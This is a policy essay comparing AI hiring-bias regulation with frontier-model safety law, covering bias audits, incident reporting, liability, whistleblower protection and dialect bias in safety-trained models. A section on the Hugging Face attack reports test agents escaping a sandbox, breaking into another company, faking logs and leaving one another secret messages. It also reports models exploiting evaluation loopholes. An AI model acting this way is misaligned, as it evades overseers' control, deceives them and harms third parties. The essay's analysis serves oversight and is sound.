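When evaluators test for a dangerous capability, the best result matters more than the average. If nine teams fail to design a working weapon with a model's help and the tenth succeeds, the model is dangerous. So it mattered that no team in Anthropic's biology tests had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the best result depends on which teams are tested. Even if one team in ten could succeed, ten teams chosen at random would all fail about 35% of the time. More time, better instructions or extra software might also raise the best score, so a low score can be due to weak testers rather than a weak model.

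Some safety questions also concern averages. To learn whether a model helps novices, evaluators can give it to a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two groups' results. If 10% succeed at a laboratory task without the model and 15% succeed with it, detecting the difference would take about 680 people in each group, by the formula above. A trial with 16 participants, the number in Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise, could detect only a very large effect.

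Discrimination can also be rare. Suppose a hiring tool normally selects 30% of disabled applicants but rejects the five in 1,000 whose CVs mention a wheelchair. Those rejections lower the group's selection rate by about 0.15 percentage points, which an audit of averages would almost certainly miss. A tester who deliberately tries unusual CVs, as a red team tries unusual attacks, is much more likely to find the problem. So although the usual tests for bias and dangerous capabilities differ, each field could use more of the other's methods.

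Both fields also need realistic tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Tests with invented CVs can have the same problem, and Karvonen and Marks found racial bias that appeared only after they added realistic details. An auditor can avoid this problem by studying a hiring tool's past decisions about real applicants. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't do the same, because there is no comparable record of AI-assisted weapons.

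### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. The law leaves out age and disability, so an audit under it would not have tested the age claim at the centre of Mobley's case.

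The law sets no passing score for an audit. Under city guidance, employers need not act on an audit's results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But other laws still forbid discrimination, and an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges whether this describes its own hiring, so two companies with identical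 software can reach opposite answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit does not show whether an employer is breaking the law.

Frontier laws largely avoid this problem. SB 53 covers developers based on computing power and revenue, which a company cannot change by describing its procedures differently.

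Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. These ratios probably make the tools look better than they are. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

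In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios. With seven ethnic categories and two sexes, an auditor compares 13 groups with the most successful one. If each ratio had a 5% chance of falling below 0.8 through bad luck, about half of fair tools would show at least one low ratio.

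The larger problem was that 83% of the audits were missing the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a hiring tool selected 32% of white applicants and 60 of the 200 applicants known to be Black, or 30%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.94, well above 0.8. But another 100 applicants did not give their ethnicity. If they were all Black and the tool rejected every one, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 60 out of 300, or 20%, and the ratio would be 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same ethnic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

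Some audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. Auditors may pool records from several companies, so an employer can post an audit that contains none of its own data. If there are too few records, auditors may use "test data", which in one case were scores from a random-number generator.

The prescribed measure can also miss disparities in who gets an interview. For tools that score applicants, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio between the two shares is a perfect 1. But the employer may interview only the ten highest scorers, and all ten could be men.

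### Enforcement since the Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP.

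DCWP received only two complaints about these tools during the two years under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). So few complaints are weak evidence that employers complied, because few applicants know which software an employer used or whether the law covers it.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a company that sells these audits, describes the city's response. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It saw no evidence of widespread violations, cited limited resources, and declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

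DCWP's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2026, he reported 52,000 inspections and several large lawsuits to the City Council but did not mention the bias-audit law (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside DCWP that would handle complaints. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described "enforcement gaps".

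WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions as an early focus. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though most of its advice concerns prices, fees and subscriptions.

### How outsiders evaluate frontier models

When METR worked at Anthropic in 2026, it could study the company's internal data and question its staff. New York bias auditors usually have less access. The software they audit usually belongs to a vendor, and Wright and colleagues explain that neither the employer nor its auditor can normally inspect the vendor's system or training data.

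Even with this access, METR could not rule out that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A bias auditor with complete records can at least count the applicants and those the tool rejected.

METR accepts no payment for this work, whereas New York's auditors depend on fees from the employers they audit. The law requires an auditor to have no financial stake in the company or the result, but an employer can still choose a different auditor next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that rated tools as having "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. METR's independence is limited in a different way. METR needs the developer's permission to see internal data, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could refuse next time.

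### What auditors need in both fields

A public body could reduce both kinds of dependence by choosing the auditor, collecting the fee from the company, and guaranteeing access. This would work equally well for hiring tools and frontier models. Research on air pollution cited by Wright and colleagues suggests that the effort would be worthwhile, because both regulated firms and outside auditors supplied false data.

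Bias auditors and safety evaluators would need different access. A bias auditor needs the applicants' records, the employer's settings and the cut-off score, but seldom needs to know how the developer protects the model from theft. A safety evaluator may need a version of the model without filters, to measure what it could do if an attacker got past them. A law could give both a right to whatever information their task requires, with a regulator to settle disputes.

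Outside testers need legal protection as well. The students in the New York study did not submit applications, because the researchers wanted to protect them from adverse consequences. As a result, they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. A researcher who asks a public model for weapons information looks just like an attacker and could lose their account. A statute could protect both kinds of tester if they followed agreed rules. The rules for safety testers would also have to specify whom to tell about a successful attack and how to keep it secret.

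Published methods help readers judge either kind of audit, although evaluators of frontier models cannot safely publish every question and answer. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format, and a version number for each tool. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and without version numbers the researchers could not tell whether a result had changed because the tool had changed. Frontier evaluators face the same difficulty when a developer updates a model after the test.

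The tests themselves have much less in common:

| | Bias audit of a hiring tool | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Applicants' records, including sex, ethnicity or age | Difficult tasks and simulated attacks, some of them secret |
| Expertise | Statistics, employment law and knowledge of the job | Biology or cybersecurity, and skill at getting the most from a model |
| Pass mark | A maximum gap between groups | A level of capability that requires stronger safeguards or stops the release |
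| What could change the result | Different applicants or a new cut-off score | Better testers, more time or new software |

A pass mark from one field may make no sense in the other. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.8 just meets the four-fifths guideline, but a filter that stopped only four in five weapons requests would be far too weak. Expertise is also hard to share between the fields. DCWP told the City Council that it "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence", and the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office when reviewing bias audits. That office could probably help with hiring software, but evaluating a model's knowledge of pathogens would also require biologists.

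### Can one argument cover safety and fairness?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a particular property. The best-known kind is the safety case, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines as an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined setting. In industries such as aerospace, developers often start the safety case early, submit it to a regulator before deployment, and revise it throughout the system's life.

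The writer begins with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Suppose the supermarket's hiring tool now runs on a frontier model that can also read email and book interviews. Its assurance case might look like this:

- Main claim: the tool is acceptable for shortlisting cashiers at this company.
  - Fairness claim: the tool does not unlawfully disadvantage any group. The evidence is last year's selection rates, tests with pairs of CVs, and records of human reviews.
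  - Safety claim: nobody can use the tool to cause severe harm. The evidence is a red team's attacks, limits on which accounts the tool can reach, and the developer's weapons tests.
  - Version claim: all this evidence applies to the version in use. The evidence is version numbers and a log of changes.

This structure makes gaps easier to see. For example, a good score on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, would not be enough to support the fairness claim. The version claim serves both purposes, since one update could change the rankings and weaken the filters.

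Safety engineers also look for common cause failures, in which one fault defeats several protections together. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.01% get past both. If both filters use the same model and share a blind spot, the figure could be close to 1%. McDermid and colleagues suggest applying this analysis to AI safeguards. It applies to fairness too, because a recruiter who trusts a hiring tool's score is not an independent check on it.

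The harder problem is that a safety case depends on where people use the system. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which must limit its force when it touches frail people in a care home but needs a reliable off switch for maintenance staff in a factory. Frontier developers mostly test what a model can do, apart from any particular use. Car makers have a procedure for analysing a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor that could go in only a few positions, and a language model has vastly more uses.

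A developer therefore cannot make the fairness claim on behalf of every employer. It can do much more to support the safety claim, because dangerous knowledge in the model is a concern for every product built on it. The developer would write one case about the model, and the supermarket would cite it in a second case about hiring. The supermarket would still have to show that the developer's evidence covers a tool with access to email.

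The two claims also need different limits. An early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework called for a safety case showing that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues object that for the most severe harms, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act. At that point, several more protections would still have to fail before anyone was hurt. If the supermarket counts unlawful rejections, it has no such buffer, because each one has already harmed an applicant.

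One document can contain both claims as long as the regulator requires each to pass separately. The regulator also has to decide who checks them. In traditional safety engineering, the checks generally become more independent as the potential harm grows. A regulator that judged harm only by the worst single outcome would send the weapons claim to outside experts and let the supermarket approve its own fairness claim, even though a biased tool could wrongly reject thousands of people.

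## Can incident reports, lawsuits and penalties enforce both?

Audits and assurance cases should catch problems before they hurt anyone. When they miss one, a regulator or court can act only after someone notices the harm, and people notice a break-in much sooner than they notice discrimination.

### How harm comes to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model used a previously unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated afterwards, thought the agents were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test.

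The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to the broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face noticed it and went to the police before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The attack could be dated, it left computer logs, and its victim had its own security staff.

A rejected job applicant has only an email as evidence. Even Mobley's more than 100 rejections prove little by themselves. If each application had a 3% chance of success, about one in 21 applicants would be rejected 100 times in a row by chance.

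Occasionally an applicant can check whether hiring software discriminated against her. The tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected a woman, then offered her an interview when she applied again with a later birth date and otherwise identical details. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which settled the case in 2023, alleged that the software had a fixed age limit, so one repeat application could expose it. If the software had only ranked older people slightly lower, she would have needed hundreds of applications to show it.

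### What companies must report

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both require companies to report serious failures, but only the EU rules cover discrimination. In the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, Article 3(49) counts a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident". The other triggers are a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) limits "critical safety incidents" to four situations:

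- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

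| | SB 53 | AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a breach affecting several countries | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | National market surveillance authority | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
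| Hugging Face attack | Not reportable, according to a state official | Not a high-risk system | Probably reportable as a cybersecurity breach |
| Biased hiring tool | Not reportable | Reportable if it leads to unlawful discrimination | Reportable if the developer learns that its model contributed |

A Californian incident report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot request a copy, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to file one.

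### The Hugging Face attack under these rules

The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only SB 53's deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena find each part of that clause uncertain. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests probably would not apply. A materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy, because a theft of test information is far less serious than mass casualties.

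Later evidence made deception easier to show. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, had already told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The clause is flawed because developers have to report only incidents that demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe, yet officials need the reports to judge which incidents do. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody has been harmed.

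The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer to this because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act exempts tests on models that are not yet on the market, but that argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model.

OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and let outsiders investigate, but it limited what they could examine. Mission Local reports that they could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The company has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

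### When does a biased hiring tool become an incident?

Suppose the supermarket's hiring tool shortlists 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones. An analyst using the formula for bias audits would need about 850 applicants in each age group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. If 100 from each group apply every month, reaching that number would take more than eight months, and no single event would start the 15-day clock.

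The software company that supplies the tool also needs the supermarket's hiring records, and it has to conclude that the gap probably broke discrimination law, a question courts can take years to decide. If the company doesn't analyse the results, it may never learn of a breach or have to report one. The reporting deadline can fall to two days if the bias affects people in several EU countries, although this kind of harm is among the slowest to detect. The reporting duty will have little effect on hiring tools before December 2027.

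Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem in safety. A company that has to report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to make them less thorough if no law sets a minimum standard for them. Colorado's repealed act avoided part of this problem by requiring lenders and employers to check for discrimination every year as well as report what they found.

Regular reports would work better than incident reports for discrimination. The supermarket could send a regulator its selection rates by age and sex every six months, whether or not anyone had complained, and the regulator could look for patterns across many employers. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports on unreleased models, partly because they reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. But an agent attacking another company would still require an immediate warning.

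### How large are the penalties?

A developer that fails to report an incident under SB 53, or breaks its own safety framework, faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. That is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the law uses to define a catastrophe. But the EU's maximum fine for a large company that breaks the high-risk rules is 3% of worldwide turnover, so it grows with the company.

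The state also has to discover the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the law provides no systematic check on compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework, according to Fortune (2026). Because companies write their own frameworks, vague wording can protect them from penalties.

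### Mobley's case against Workday

Mobley mainly has to prove that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which the court has so far found only plausible, and that Workday's software disproportionately disadvantaged people over 40. He does not have to prove intent, as Fisher Phillips stresses in its warning to software suppliers. Workday could still win the age claim by showing that the software relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is an easier defence than the "business necessity" that applies to race and sex.

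The parties also disagree about whether the federal age law lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over unintentional discrimination. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that it does not. The district court hearing Mobley's case ruled in 2017 that it does, but Workday argued that a later Supreme Court decision had undermined that ruling, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The judge has let the claims about age, Black applicants and women continue but has dismissed one about Asian Americans. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the June 2026 decision on Workday's motion to dismiss did not settle the merits.

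If the applicants win the age claim, the court can order changes to the software and award lost pay, doubled if the violation was wilful. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a notice from their lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). The next major step is a hearing in March 2027 on whether they can continue as a group, which matters because very few could afford to sue alone.

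The agency question matters beyond Workday because, if a supplier can be an agent, applicants can sue the company that sells the software instead of every employer that used it. Applicants will probably have to do much of the enforcement themselves. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the EEOC had not brought its own case over an employer's use of AI.

### California's case against OpenAI

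California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

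The state relies on two general laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it must prove that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public, for example because the company promised constant oversight that it did not provide. To prove a public nuisance, it must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the whole public. The nuisance claim is riskier because much of the danger lies in attacks that have not happened. There is some precedent for making companies pay to remove a danger. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies must help pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous.

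The attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost and to pay $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation, since 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI $200,000 and a million misled customers would cost it $2.5 billion.

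No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and points to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The attorney general says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to get evidence that a voluntary disclosure left out.

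Mobley's suit is mainly about compensating people for past decisions, while California's is mainly about preventing future attacks. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models could therefore improve safety more than the penalties would, though it may take years to obtain.

### Facebook's job adverts

Two European equality bodies have also applied ordinary equality law, rather than AI-specific rules, to algorithms. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's system for showing job adverts indirectly discriminated by sex. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year.

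The evidence in these cases came from Global Witness, which had placed its own adverts and looked at the audience figures Facebook gives to advertisers. Once those figures suggested discrimination, Meta had to provide a convincing explanation. The cases did not require a victim who knew what she had missed. A woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job has even less evidence of discrimination than a rejected applicant.

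The decisions were not binding, however, so the two equality bodies could not force Meta to change Facebook. Such bodies can establish that a system discriminates, and their findings can help people who go to court. This approach would be hard to copy for catastrophic risks, because no general law defines how dangerous a model may be in the way equality law defines discrimination.

### Why liability fails in different ways

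Liability prevents harm if a company expects to pay for the damage it causes. What it expects to pay is roughly

expected payment = probability of harm × share of harm that leads to successful claims × the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects 20,000 people every year, costing them $60 million in lost earnings. If all of them received compensation, the supplier would save money by fixing the tool for anything less than $60 million a year. If only one victim in 50 makes a successful claim, the supplier expects to pay $1.2 million a year and has little reason to spend more than that on a fix. Lawmakers can correct this by making discrimination easier to detect, allowing group claims like Mobley's, or raising the damages for each successful claim.

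If a frontier developer with $100 billion in assets had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $2 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so it would expect to pay only $100 million a year, even if every victim would win in court. A precaution that removed the risk for $500 million a year would prevent four times that much expected damage, yet it would cost the company five times what it saved in liability. Higher court awards would not help, because the company would already be bankrupt. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

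The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making up the difference with punitive damages for smaller incidents. A court that found a developer liable for a near miss would add damages for the catastrophe the same conduct might have caused. In the example, the company's assets leave $1.9 billion of expected damage uncovered each year. If the company had a near miss once every ten years on average, the punitive damages for each would have to be $19 billion, which it could pay.

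The Hugging Face attack is the sort of event Weil has in mind, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The attack also did limited financial damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation.

### Insurance, licences and orders to stop

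A legislature could require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge less for safer practices. This already works to some extent for discrimination, since many employers buy cover for claims by workers and applicants, and insurers can learn from past cases. For AI catastrophes, insurers have no past losses to price from, and they can cover only a limited amount. A $20 billion policy would cover 1% of the $2 trillion loss. The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required operators to buy insurance and capped their liability, and it later added a shared industry fund. The cap means that victims or taxpayers may have to bear the largest losses.

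Licensing avoids the problem of payment because a company must satisfy an authority before anything goes wrong. This is a stronger reason to license a few frontier developers than thousands of hiring tools, whose victims a court can usually compensate. But a licence required only for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. The authority would also have to set conditions for testing unreleased models and using them internally, such as monitoring and a secure sandbox.

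The power to stop a system is useful for both goals. If a regulator suspends a biased hiring tool after six months, it protects everyone who would have applied later, and the company can still compensate the earlier applicants. If a model could help someone make a weapon, the regulator has to act before anyone misuses it, and once the model's weights are public, no one can recall every copy. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model, and national authorities can do the same with high-risk systems. SB 53 gives no official an equivalent power.

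### Which disclosures do whistleblower laws protect?

Employees may know about an escaped agent or a biased tool long before a regulator does. Whether the law protects them depends on their job and what they report.

| What the employee reports | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The developer broke its safety framework | SB 53 for safety staff, general labour law for others | AI Act, if this also breaches the Act |
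| A catastrophic danger, with no law broken | SB 53, for safety staff only | No clear protection |
| A hiring tool discriminates unlawfully | General labour law | Equality law, and the AI Act if the provider also breached its duties |

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the act does not mention journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal,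 the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Suppose a safety engineer at OpenAI had noticed in May that agents were getting online. The engineer could have reported fairly safely that the company was breaking its own framework, but would have found it harder to show that the agents posed a catastrophic danger. A colleague who maintained the servers might not have counted as safety staff, and would then have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reasonably believes that someone has broken a law.

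The same general law protects an employee who reports unlawful bias, so California's protection for reporting discrimination covers more people than its protection for reporting catastrophic danger. The general law is less helpful to an analyst who finds a worrying gap between age groups but has no reason yet to think it illegal.

In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former workers as well as current employees, and in some circumstances lets them go public. The directive does not cover discrimination law, but EU equality law separately forbids employers from punishing workers who complain of unequal treatment. Once the high-risk rules apply, the directive will protect an engineer who reports that a provider never examined its data for bias. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter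 asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports, and the office opened one in November 2025.

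## Does making a model safer make it fairer?

Making a model safer sometimes also makes it fairer, which leaves a developer subject to both kinds of law with less to do. But experiments since 2024 have found that safety training can remove open prejudice while leaving hidden prejudice in place, and that safety filters make more mistakes with some people than with others.

### Hidden judgements about dialect

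Many developers train models on human feedback, which means that people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. This helps teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid insults. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also removes racism. Without mentioning race, they showed 12 models tweets in African American English and standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and asked what the writers were like. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy".

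The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored the adjectives each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question named African Americans openly, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect indicated race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two models also differed in other ways, and the study's conviction task was unrealistic because courts don't decide guilt from a tweet. Still, a developer who had asked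 only the open question would have thought the bias was fixed.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about these texts.

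| Question about the text or writer | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Would you hire the writer? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The result on hiring is more worrying than the one on tone, because the question about tone partly measures conventions of formal writing. Names had the opposite effect on hiring, with all 19 models rating people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Karvonen and Marks found the same direction of bias with CVs. Yet 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the one bias that auditors check most often.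 That would explain the pattern, but he could not test it because he did not compare the models before and after safety training.

Recruiters usually compare applicants with each other, which can make the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, first separately and then side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference between its ratings of the dialects, in standard deviations, was 52% larger side by side. Naming the dialects increased the difference further for two of the three models, so safety training does not reliably suppress bias even when the dialects are named.

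### Does safety training cause the hidden bias?

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing Llama 3 70B before and after safety training. They first asked the model directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative ideas. Safety training cut agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%. They then asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would give "black" the negative word half the time. Llama 3 did so 64.1% of the time before safety training and 91.4% of the time after it.

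Sun and colleagues looked for the cause inside a smaller version of the model. After safety training, the model tended to represent "black" as a colour when the context was ambiguous, so they think it did not apply the habits it had learned about race. When they inserted internal activations from a prompt that was clearly about race, biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This fix made the model represent race more strongly, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by removing race from the model's internal calculations.

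It is unclear whether the word test shows how the model would treat real people. If the model reads "black" as a colour, linking it with a revolver may reveal little about how it would treat a Black applicant. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the trained model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%.

Some evidence also suggests that safety training reduces dialect differences. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with a version that lacked safeguards. On questions in African American English, the two were about equally accurate, but the version without safeguards gave answers that scored 11% higher for ease of reading, which the paper treats as a sign of greater bias. But this comparison used only questions in that dialect, so the version without safeguards may have written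 more plainly for everyone.

Much of the bias probably arises before safety training begins. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 and several open models still reasoned less well about problems written in African American English. Early in training, a model's weight updates for the same problem in two dialects pointed in less similar directions than its updates for two unrelated texts in standard English. Later training can also fail to remove the bias. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings. When the model rated tweets separately, this training reduced the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others.

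### Filters that make more mistakes with some groups

A safety filter can block something harmless or miss something harmful, and three studies from 2026 found that both errors can vary by group.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) translated 4,616 image requests into five English dialects and compared how filters treated them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran filters on sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or origin. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested models as hate speech detectors on 421 sentences, changing only the group mentioned.

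| What the filter did | Comparison group | Affected group |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T blocked harmless image requests | Standard American English: 15.6% | African American English: 32.4%; Chicano English: 43.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool caught harmful image requests | Standard American English: 30.0% | African American English: 26.9%; Jamaican English: 25.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 flagged sentences from the web | Mentions of cisgender people: 21.5% | Mentions of transgender people: 38.1% |
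| Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements | About six other groups: roughly 1.5% | About women: roughly 10% |

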